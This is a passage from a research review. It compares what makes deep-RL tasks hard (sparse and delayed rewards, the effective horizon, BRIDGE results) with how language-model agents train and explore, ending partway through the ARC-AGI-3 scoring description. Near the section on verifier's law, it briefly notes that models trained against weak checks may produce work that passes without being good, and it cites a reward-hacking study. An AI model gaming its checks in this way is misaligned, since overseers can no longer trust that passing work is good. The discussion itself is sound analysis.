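"Easy" and "hard" are relative to the other Procgen games. In Plunder, for instance, the player must shoot only objects that match a picture, and neural networks have trouble learning to tell whether two objects are the same. A second algorithm's scores correlated significantly with PPO's.

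The researchers also tested whether the grouping was useful. They trained a network without rewards to pick out objects from their motion, then gave its output to the agents. Across the benchmark, this helped only on the games they had rated as hard to see.

However, the reward test could badly misjudge a game like Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that never finds a reward scores no worse when the researchers withhold three-quarters of the rewards, so the game would look easy. The method also needs agents that are already trained. Govindarajan and colleagues ran about 450 experiments, which took more than 10,000 hours on graphics processors.

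### Learning from random play

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a measure of difficulty that depends only on the game. They started from the surprising observation that in many games, the best action for a player who will press random buttons from then on (the action with the highest Q-value under random play) is also the best action for a perfect player.

In the deep sea game, this can hold in one version and fail in a version one row longer. Suppose the player moves randomly after the first step. With ten rows, moving right first gives a one in 512 chance of the one-point prize. That chance is worth about 0.002 points and the penalty for the move is 0.001, so moving right is better. With eleven rows and the same penalty, the chance is one in 1,024, which is worth slightly less than the penalty. Moving left then looks better, although a perfect player would still move right.

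Looking further ahead solves this. If the player tries every possible sequence of three moves and plays randomly only after that, moving right three times gives a one in 256 chance of reaching the prize. That chance is worth 0.0039 points and the moves lose 0.003 points, so moving right looks better again.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It chooses the actions for a game one at a time, starting with the first:

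1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. Try each sequence m times. Each time, replay the actions already chosen, then the sequence, then press random buttons until the game ends.
3. Average the total scores for each sequence.
4. Keep the first action of the best sequence, and repeat the process for the next step of the game.

Suppose a game has A possible actions and lasts T steps. There are A^k sequences of k actions, and GORP plays each one m times for T steps. It repeats this for each of the T actions it has to choose, so it takes T² × A^k × m steps of play in total.

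A larger k means more sequences to try, but each sequence may need fewer plays. The effective horizon, H, is the cheapest combination:

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of plays per sequence that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding a perfect policy. The logarithm converts plays into steps of lookahead. In a game with two buttons, doubling the number of plays adds 1 to the result, the same as looking one step further ahead. If GORP needs 128 plays per sequence when k is 1, the formula gives 1 + 7 = 8. If it needs eight plays when k is 3, the formula gives 3 + 3 = 6. If no other k gives a smaller value, H is 6.

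With the best k and m, GORP's cost is:

T² × A^H

The exponent in the worst-case formula is T, the full length of the game. If H is much smaller than T, the game is far easier to learn than you would expect from its length.

Like GORP, PPO and DQN start by exploring randomly, though they work differently. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two variants of GORP that are closer to PPO and DQN, and proved that the effective horizon also sets an upper limit on how much training these variants need.

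### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues use three small games to show how rewards affect H. In each, only one sequence of actions is perfect. The sparse version gives one point only for completing the whole sequence. The dense version gives a point for each correct action until the first mistake. The delayed version gives the same points as the dense one, but only at the end.

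The table applies GORP to versions with two buttons. It assumes that GORP chooses at random when two sequences have the same average score.

| Version | H with 10 steps | Cost in steps | H with 20 steps | Cost in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | About 9 | About 48,000 | About 19 | About 190 million |
| Dense | 1 | 200 | 1 | 800 |
| Delayed | 1 | 200 | 1 | 800 |

In the dense version, a correct first action always earns at least one point and a wrong one earns nothing, so GORP needs to try each button only once. In the sparse version, nearly every play scores zero whichever button GORP presses first. With ten steps, GORP needs about 240 plays per button to have an even chance of getting the whole sequence right, and that number roughly doubles with each extra step.

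Delaying the points doesn't make these games harder to learn, because GORP adds up the whole score before comparing actions. Rare rewards do make learning hard.

Delay alone can still hurt a real agent, as it hurt IMPALA in Catch. H measures whether random play contains the information an agent needs, but an agent can be bad at extracting that information. Laidlaw and colleagues' tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because they used games of at most 200 steps and turned discounting off in most of them.

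Misleading rewards can raise H to its maximum. In a fourth game from Laidlaw and colleagues, a wrong first move scores three-quarters of a point but makes any further reward impossible. The perfect sequence scores one point, which arrives only at the end. GORP takes the immediate reward unless it tries every sequence to the end of the game. This is an extreme version of the greed traps in *Deceptive Games*.

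Laidlaw and colleagues applied the measure to a version of the game Freeway with 50 steps and three possible actions. Random play rarely gets the chicken across, but its Q-values still rank the actions correctly. At one point, going up has a Q-value of 0.136 under random play and waiting has 0.118. Under perfect play, the values are 5 and 4.

The gap between 0.136 and 0.118 is small, so GORP needs many plays to detect it. The number of plays grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. Even so, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that H is at most 10.2, far less than the game's 50 steps. PPO and DQN both found a perfect policy in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10^25.

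### A test on 155 environments

Calculating H requires a complete table of what each action does in every situation in a game. Laidlaw and colleagues built such tables for 155 environments, a collection they call BRIDGE. It contains 67 shortened Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 puzzles from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with doors and keys. None involves chance. They trained PPO and DQN on each environment for up to five million steps and counted a success only if the algorithm found a perfect policy.

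They first checked whether the best action under random play was always the best under perfect play:

| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random play identifies the best actions | 80 | 24 |
| Random play does not | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where random play identified the best actions and in 29% of the others. Whether random play identified the best actions predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.72, about the same as the "hard exploration" label for DQN's Atari results.

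The property leaves out an important source of difficulty, the number of plays an agent needs to tell which action is better. It holds in the sparse game above because the correct first button has a slightly better chance of leading to the prize, but an agent would need an enormous number of plays to notice the difference. The effective horizon accounts for the number of plays needed, and it predicted failure much better.

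The next table compares the amount of play implied by H with other predictors. The correlations are rank correlations with the amount of play each algorithm needed, and they cover only the environments where it succeeded. The AUROCs measure how well each predictor separates the environments where the algorithm succeeded from those where it failed.

| Predictor | PPO correlation | PPO AUROC | DQN correlation | DQN AUROC |
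|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, from the number of actions and steps | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Number of situations, actions and steps | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Time for random play to try every action everywhere | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Lookahead needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| The other algorithm's actual learning cost | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

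The effective horizon was the best predictor among the measures calculated from the games themselves. It predicted PPO's results slightly better than DQN's actual results did. Two other measures, which roughly correspond to familiar explanations of failure, also predicted it fairly well. One is the time random play takes to try everything, which measures how hard a game is to explore. The other is the lookahead measure, which treats late rewards as a difficulty.

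With the best cut-off, the effective horizon correctly predicted success or failure in 86% of the environments for both PPO and DQN. Always predicting success would have been right in 61% of them for PPO and 75% for DQN. The 86% slightly overstates the measure's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same environments.

The measure was less accurate at predicting how much play the algorithms needed. Its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. That is far better than the worst-case formula, which was typically wrong by a factor of more than ten billion, but it isn't precise enough for planning a training budget.

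The test was also not a true forecast. Laidlaw and colleagues noticed the pattern in random play while studying BRIDGE, developed the effective horizon from it, and then tested the measure on the same environments. These environments also overlap a good deal, since eight are Breakout cut to different lengths and another eight are Freeway.

### Extra rewards and a head start

A useful measure should also predict what happens when researchers make a game easier. Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with extra rewards for moving towards the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They designed these rewards not to change the optimal policy. In another test, on 82 environments, they started PPO from a policy that already had some skill, gained by imitating human players for Atari and by training on other levels for Procgen.

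The definition of H uses random play by default, but the same calculation works with any starting policy. A game can therefore have a large effective horizon for a beginner and a small one for an agent that already knows roughly what to do. This matters for language models because they start with knowledge from their training.

The table compares predicted and actual changes in the amount of play needed. "Typical error" is the factor by which the predicted change was wrong, so a perfect prediction would score 1. Several of the older measures don't depend on rewards or starting policies, so they always predict no change.

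| Test | Predictor | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rewards, PPO | Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| | Lookahead ignoring later rewards | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| | No change | 0.00 | 1.3 |
| Extra rewards, DQN | Effective horizon | 0.35 | 12 |
| | Lookahead ignoring later rewards | 0.70 | 12 |
| | No change | 0.00 | 1.9 |
| Head start, PPO | Effective horizon | 0.57 | 2.7 |
| | Time for random play to try everything | −0.36 | 25,000 |
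| | No change | 0.00 | 2.2 |

The effective horizon gave some idea of which environments would benefit most, but assuming no change predicted the size of the benefit more accurately in all three tests. The simpler lookahead measure also ranked the effects of extra rewards on DQN better than the effective horizon did. These results support a weaker claim than Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that the effective horizon accurately predicts these effects.

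The extra-reward results leave out environments where the algorithm failed both with and without the extra rewards. So they can't show whether the measure predicts when extra rewards will turn failure into success, which is what a researcher with a failing agent most wants to know.

### Short games and perfect scores

The BRIDGE versions of Atari games are very short because a full table of situations quickly becomes too large. Laidlaw and colleagues stopped at 100 million situations. In most games, the agent chose only two actions a second, so an episode of ten steps lasted five seconds. The next table gives the researchers' tightest upper limits on H for five of these games and the amount of training each limit implies.

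| Game | Steps | Possible actions | Limit on H | Implied cost in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 10 | 18 | 4.1 | 14 million |
| Skiing | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 million |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 15 | 18 | 8.2 | 4 trillion |
| Freeway | 50 | 3 | 8.1 | 18 million |
| Breakout | 200 | 4 | 114.9 | About 6 × 10^73 |

H is hard to compare between games because the amount of training it implies also depends on the number of possible actions. Skiing has the largest possible H for its length but the lowest implied amount of training in the table. Montezuma's Revenge has a lower H, but its 18 possible actions make the implied amount hundreds of thousands of times higher.

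Private Eye looks fairly easy in BRIDGE, although DQN reached only 3% of the human score on the full game. BRIDGE covers the first five seconds, which don't include the long search that DQN failed at. Four of the seven Atari games with sparse rewards (Gravitar, Pitfall, Solaris and Venture) aren't in BRIDGE.

Breakout has the opposite problem. By this measure, 100 seconds of it are hopelessly difficult, but DQN scored 13 times as high as the human tester on the full game. One reason is that H measures how hard it is to play perfectly, and an agent can beat a human without playing perfectly.

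The measure also ignores generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one situation to similar ones. In a 15-second version of Pong, H implies that learning takes roughly five billion steps. GORP needed more than 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learned how to hit the ball once and reused the skill each time it came back. GORP has to work out each hit separately.

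The researchers also tested GORP on full-length versions of seven Atari games, for which they couldn't calculate H. With k set to 1, GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two games and beat one of them on three more, so random play can be informative in long games too. But none of the seven games has sparse rewards, and the researchers removed all randomness from the games, which allowed GORP to replay a fixed list of button presses.

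### Adding chance

GORP depends on returning to exactly the same situation each time, which is usually impossible in a game with random events. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to such games by adding sticky actions to the BRIDGE environments, which randomly repeat an agent's previous action.

The results of random play still predicted difficulty well. In more than half of the environments, an agent could get at least 95% of the best possible result just by choosing the actions that had the best average results when followed by random play. PPO was most likely to succeed in those environments.

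The new version of the measure uses the smallest gap, Δ_k, between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions after looking k steps ahead:

H = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ_k²))

The formula assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a game with two buttons, a gap of one-eighth at k = 1 gives 1 + log₂ 64 = 7.

The researchers also replaced GORP with an algorithm called SQIRL. SQIRL collects random plays and trains a neural network to predict the final score from each situation and action. It then trains the network a few more times to look further ahead. The network can make predictions for new situations, so SQIRL, unlike GORP, can generalise and doesn't have to return to the same situation.

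Laidlaw and colleagues reported in a presentation of this work that PPO solved 98 of the sticky-action environments, DQN 78, SQIRL 77 and GORP 29. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed.

This supports the idea that deep RL works when random play gives useful guidance. It is less useful for forecasting, because SQIRL is a deep RL algorithm that has to train on the game. The environments were also the same short ones as before.

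### Does one measure work for every game?

In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested whether measures based on a full table of the game can predict DQN's performance. They built a library called Pharos, which can show an agent the same game either as an image or as a list of numbers, such as object positions. The rules are the same in both cases, so measures based on the table don't change.

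The researchers trained DQN on many versions of four games. Two were small grid games with fewer than 100 situations, and the others were versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions. They measured regret, the total reward an agent misses during training compared with perfect play.

The input format made a large difference to how well DQN performed. It did better with the list of numbers in the simple grid game, but better with the image in Freeway and Breakout, even though the list described those games completely. Conserva and colleagues suggest that neural networks may struggle with the long lists needed to describe many objects.

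They then fitted statistical models to predict DQN's regret from three measures: the number of steps between distant situations, how much worse the wrong actions are than the right ones, and an effective horizon. A single model for all the games explained only 8% or 9% of the variation in regret, even when it also included the type of game and the format.

| Models fitted | Share of variation explained |
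|---|---|
| One for everything | 8–9% |
| One for each format | 48% overall (30% for images, 60% for lists) |
| One for each game | 65% overall |
| Frozen Lake, a small grid game | 96% |
| Breakout | 92% |
| Freeway | 67% |
| Simple grid | 42% |

The measures predicted difficulty much better within a single game than across different games, but which measures helped varied from game to game. All three helped in Frozen Lake, but only the format had a statistically significant effect in Freeway. A formula that works well for one game may therefore be useless for another.

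However, the four models for individual games have 20 adjustable numbers between them, compared with eight in the single model, and extra numbers always help a model fit the data it was built from. The researchers don't report how well the models predict new games, but the 65% probably overstates it.

These results are compatible with the effective horizon's strong performance on BRIDGE because the two tests measured different things. Laidlaw and colleagues ranked environments by how much play an algorithm needed to become perfect. Conserva and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the total reward DQN missed, on a narrower set of games. They also changed the format, which no measure based on the table can reflect.

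### The cost of a forecast

Even for small games, calculating the effective horizon can take longer than training an agent. Laidlaw and colleagues needed from less than a minute to about five days to build and analyse each table, with up to 500 gigabytes of memory. Training PPO or DQN for five million steps generally took between two and eight hours. For a real task, such as repairing software, nobody can list every possible situation, as such a table requires.

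A forecaster without a game's full table could run GORP and use the amount of play it needs as the prediction. In BRIDGE, this gave an AUROC of 0.77 for PPO's failures and 0.80 for DQN's, well below the 0.92 for the calculated effective horizon. Using one deep RL algorithm's results to predict the other's gave 0.84 and 0.86. Without the full table, then, a similar agent's results on the same game are a better guide to failure than GORP.

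## Why might the same properties act differently on a language model?

The properties that hurt deep RL agents could affect a language-model agent during training or during a run. In training, rewards change the model, so training can fail if rewards are rare. During a run, the agent usually sees only the results of its commands and no rewards, and in that case rare rewards can't directly hold it back.

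A language model's prior knowledge can also shorten the effective horizon, so it may manage tasks that are hopeless for random button presses.

### When every attempt fails

Developers often train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, say eight, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

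advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of the eight attempts succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed one about −0.4.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each one scores the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rewards from such a problem have no effect on the model. DQN got stuck in the same way on Montezuma's Revenge.

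A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance (0.99^8) of failing eight times in a row, so only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts contain a success. That share rises to 57% with a success rate of 10% and falls below 1% with a success rate of 0.1%.

One remedy is to move attempts from easy problems to hard ones. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed group size gives easy problems more attempts than they need. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the model with a 1% success rate would have a 47% chance of at least one success.

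*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse on tests when they had failed every attempt at a larger share of their training problems, with a correlation of −0.86. That fits the theory, but differences in model ability could also explain the correlation, because a weaker model would fail more often on both the training problems and the test.

Cai and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained five fairly small models on maths problems and measured the share of test problems each model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary training lowered this share by an average of 0.5 percentage points, though it often made the models more likely to succeed on a single attempt. It mostly made them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

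The researchers then tried a curriculum of three rounds. In each round, they found the limit of what the model could solve and trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems around that limit. They then returned to reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than with the original models. The teacher supplied solutions that the models had rarely or never found in their own attempts, much as human demonstrations did for some Atari agents.

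### Rewards along the way

Maths problems are short compared with most agent tasks. In a simulated task described in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a single success took over 12 million attempts. That is about as rare as guessing 23 or 24 coin tosses in a row. The paper's method rewards the model for reaching intermediate points, which another language model extracts from a known solution. This works like the extra rewards in the 20-press game, but somebody must already have solved the problem.

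Researchers have tried several other ways to reward partial progress on agent tasks:

- **Partial credit.** *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a method that gives research agents a bonus for finding key people, places or things on the way to an answer.
- **Growing time limits.** *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours. It starts with short time limits, lengthens them in stages and has a judge model score the agent's code against a list of criteria.
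- **Milestones.** *MileGPO* (2026) looks for states that mark progress in successful attempts. On household and shopping tasks, using these milestones alone could give credit to the wrong steps. The method worked better when it also weighed how reliable each milestone was.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a novelty bonus. They listed important places, objects and possible actions in three text-based worlds (household chores, science experiments and crafting). They then alternated between rewarding agents for completing tasks and for discovering items on the list. The table shows average success rates.

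| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Exploration reward only | 39.0% | 48.7% |
| Task reward only | 68.4% | 73.9% |
| Both rewards | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Both, with time to explore before each task | 73.1% | 79.5% |

The exploration reward alone roughly doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate, although the model never received a reward for finishing a task. Burda and colleagues' novelty bonus had worked in much the same way on Montezuma's Revenge. But the task reward produced most of the improvement, and adding the exploration reward to it raised the success rate by only about three points. These models could already complete some tasks before training, so they didn't face the worst form of the all-fail problem.

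Larger models may have less need for rewards that change in stages and for extra exploration. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that smaller models benefit from both, while larger ones learn faster with simpler, frequent rewards.

### Which step earned the reward?

Delayed rewards cause a different problem in GRPO than they did in DQN. In DQN, credit for a reward had to travel back one step at a time, and a discount shrank it on the way. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO usually gives every token, or piece of text, in an attempt the same advantage. A success at the end of a long task therefore counts as much for the first step as for the last.

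But useful and useless steps get the same credit. If an agent opens the wrong file, wastes ten commands and then fixes the bug, training makes all of those steps more likely. If it does 50 steps well and gets the last one wrong, training discourages all 51. These errors can average out over many attempts, but long agent tasks take a lot of compute to repeat. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a related fault in GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average from the start of the task, even when the agent has since reached a much better or worse position.

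Even agents with high discount factors had difficulty working out which actions earned the late reward in Skiing. Language models have this problem too, but discounting mostly doesn't shrink their late rewards.

### Working without a score

While an agent is working on a task, the closest thing it has to a reward is a check it can do itself. A coding agent can run tests, read the error and try again, but an agent writing a market analysis may get no sign that it went wrong on the second step.

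Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it could notice and repair half of its mistakes, it would finish 61% of the time. Feedback that helps an agent catch its mistakes can therefore matter as much as skill at the individual steps.

A task can be easy to check in training but not during a run. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition maths, where the trainer has an answer key but the model doesn't. Sparse reward in training and sparse feedback during a run are therefore separate properties, and a forecaster would need to measure both.

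The harm from a mistake can also appear late in a run. A language model may know from its training that deleting a database is irreversible, whereas a deep RL agent usually had to learn about such dangers by failing. But the language model normally gets only one attempt. Still, irreversible mistakes explained few of the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tasks. None of the training studies above varied only how late the harm appeared.

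### Knowledge in place of random search

A deep RL agent facing 1,682 unfamiliar buttons can do little except try them. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave language models a similar problem with 1,682 films. The model picked ten films, and a standard algorithm then learned which of them a particular user liked best. Mistral-7B, a small model, picked films that earned 735 points on average, compared with 570 for ten random films.

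The same knowledge can mislead an agent. In a bandit problem, the player repeatedly chooses between several options with unknown payoffs. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points every time, and changed only the options' names. In one version, the options were items of clothing to recommend to a user, and either the most or the least suitable item paid best. The table shows regret, which is 0 for always choosing the best option and 1 for always choosing the worst.

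| Model | Helpful names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A standard bandit algorithm, which ignores names, scored 0.15. All three models beat it when the names were helpful. When the names were misleading, the models kept choosing options whose names sounded right, although trying each option once would have shown which gave the highest reward. Austin and colleagues ran each version only ten times and made the names misleading on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in real work. Gemini also resisted most of the other misleading names in the study.

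*EvoBelief* (2026) describes the same pattern in small grid worlds. An agent that relied on its prior knowledge did well when the world mostly worked as it expected, but almost always failed when one hidden rule contradicted that knowledge.

Further training doesn't necessarily fix this. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering better ones. Prompts to explore and a training term that encourages varied actions didn't solve the problem. These models stopped exploring because they found a reward so easily, unlike DQN, which failed on some games because it never found any.

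### Do language models explore during a run?

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 mostly failed to explore well in a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it. The only set-up that explored well used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a ready-made summary of each button's results and instructions to reason step by step.

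Small models still have this problem. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B on a similar task with 500 presses. In 85% to 90% of runs at ordinary settings, the model never chose the best button during the second half, compared with about 1% of runs for a standard bandit algorithm. Making the model's output more random removed these failures, but the model still chose the best button less often than the algorithm did.

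Gurjar and colleagues' method asks the model to list several actions and drops any it has already tried in the same situation. This raised Qwen-2.5 7B's score from 31% to 46% in a set of text-based cooking games. The method works like a novelty bonus but requires no training.

Newer models are much better at interpreting results. When Harris and Slivkins showed models the results for five buttons and asked which had done best, GPT-5-mini was always right, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often weren't. So the 2024 failures may have come partly from misreading the evidence. In harder versions, where the best button depended on other numbers, all the models did worse than simple linear regression.

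*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how well models gather evidence and how well they use it. In the task, one of four buttons turned a light red 90% of the time, and the others did so 50% of the time. The player had between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons temporarily blocked, and then had to name the 90% button. A perfect player would succeed 68% of the time. People succeeded 61% of the time, about the same as the best models.

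Misinterpreting evidence and choosing uninformative button presses both lowered the models' success rates. Longer reasoning reduced the first loss by 10.9 percentage points, but the second by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at gathering it. The best strategy was usually to keep pressing the most suspicious button, so the models' problem wasn't simply that they varied their presses too little.

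Models also differ in how much they explore a larger environment. Ye and colleagues gave agents up to 100 steps to explore text-based worlds without a task. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the items on the researchers' list, GPT-4.1 found 49.3% and Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. After Qwen3-4B was trained only to complete tasks, it found 18.8%. Notes from Claude's exploration raised the success rate of a separate Qwen3-4B agent by 8.6 points, while notes from Qwen3-4B's own exploration lowered it by 2.2 points.

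These agents had been told to explore. Without that instruction, even a strong model may stop exploring too soon. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 tried to combine two gems, failed, and wrote a rule never to combine gems of that level. It then repeated a mediocre plan instead of testing other combinations. This single example doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

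### Finding information and using it

A language-model agent normally has a transcript of everything it has seen and done, so it could solve the T-Maze by rereading the signal. The transcript can become too long for the model to read at once, but until then, finding the right information in it is often harder than retaining it.

In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find an item that someone mentioned indirectly in conversation. They often chose correctly once the item appeared in their search results, but in many failed runs it never appeared. Gemini 3 Flash did best, apparently because it searched more widely.

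Even finding the information may not be enough. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested three models on three sets of tasks, placing complete solutions where the agents would come across them.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
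| Software bugs (SWE-Bench) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

More reasoning helped on the first two sets but hardly at all on the third. Giving agents a special editing tool improved their success rate but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues concluded that agents look for information they expect and ignore the rest. But a model might avoid opening a file labelled as the solution because it treats doing so as cheating, so the results may overstate how often agents ignore useful surprises.

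More reasoning also didn't help GPT-5.5 in *CausalGame* (2026), which tests agents on games with hidden causes. The best possible strategy survives about 82% of the time, while GPT-5.5 survived 66.8% at its standard reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. GPT-5.5 gained 6.6 points with an agent scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.2, so the effect of hidden information also depends on the software around the model.

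### Verifier's law

If training depends on checkable rewards, AI should improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this "verifier's law". It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

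1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely reflects the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku easily meets the first four, but a new diet doesn't, because it could take years to find out whether it works. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy similarly argues, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI can learn. He adds that the agent must be able to start again and make many attempts, which is easy in a video game but not in a negotiation with a real customer.

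Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few measurements of progress on hard-to-verify tasks to compare with these successes. A proper test would also need to track progress over time, since METR's messiness factors were associated with lower success rates but not with slower improvement.

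Easy verification isn't enough either. Montezuma's Revenge meets Wei's first four conditions, because the game immediately calculates an undisputed score and researchers can run many copies. DQN still scored zero. Even a perfect checker doesn't help a model that fails every attempt. Wei's law covers only solvable tasks, and it is hard to know in advance which tasks are solvable.

Other objections concern the check itself. Alperen Keles argues that a program can check only what somebody decided to test, and that two people would write different tests for the same software. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that people often miss flaws in finished work, and expects that most household products have faults that buyers don't notice but would pay to avoid. Training against a weak check could produce work that passes without being good.

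Verifier's law plausibly explains which tasks developers can train on most easily. It is less useful for predicting how a particular run will go, because that also depends on what the agent already knows and what it can check as it works.

### How closely do the properties correspond?

In this table, an analogy is strong if much the same mechanism causes failure in both kinds of agent, and weak if the resemblance is looser or the evidence is limited.

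| Property | Mechanism in deep RL | Counterpart for language models | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Random play finds no reward, so all actions look equally good | In training, every attempt in a group fails and the model learns nothing | Strong |
| | | In a run, the agent has no test to show that it is off course | Weak |
| Delayed reward | Credit reaches the wrong actions | In training, good and bad steps in an attempt get the same credit | Strong |
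| | Discounting shrinks late rewards | GRPO usually gives the first step as much credit as the last | Absent |
| Delayed danger | The agent can't tell that its position is already lost | In a run, the agent makes a mistake that it can't undo | Weak |
| Partial observability | An agent without memory can't tell two situations apart | The transcript serves as a memory until it grows too long | Weak |
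| | The agent doesn't gather the information it needs | In a run, the agent stops searching too soon or ignores what it finds | Strong |
| Long horizon | Length alone predicts failure poorly | In training, success becomes rarer when more steps must go right before any reward | Strong only when rewards are also sparse |
| | | In a run, there are more steps at which an uncorrected mistake can ruin the task | Weak |

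## How did language models fare in games built on these properties?

Games allow a fairly direct comparison between the two kinds of agent, because researchers can give a language model the same obstacles that stopped DQN. The largest such test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games with no instructions or stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, released it in March 2026. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans scored 100% and leading AI models scored 0.26%. By November, a language model had also scored 100%, but only with software that helped it remember.

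### Games without instructions

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the player has to discover both what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. In ls20, a game from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player has to carry a symbol across a map and transform it on the way to match another object.

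The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable objects and any resemblance to existing games. A language model may know from its training that a key opens a door in Montezuma's Revenge, but that knowledge is of little use in these games.

Rewards are sparse, because the only sign of success is finishing a level. The designers checked this with random play and required every level after the first to remain unfinished after a million random steps. The rules are also hidden, so the agent can learn them only by trying things out.

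The other properties are much weaker in ARC-AGI-3, which makes it a poor test of delayed danger. One game's sixth level takes a person about 50 actions, which is short by Atari standards. Mistakes are rarely final, since some games have an undo action and human testers could restart a level at any time.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. "Humans score 100%" therefore means that each game can be finished by some untrained people, not by most. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

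### How the score works

An agent gets credit for finishing a level and loses credit for using more actions than people did:

level score = (human's actions / agent's actions)²

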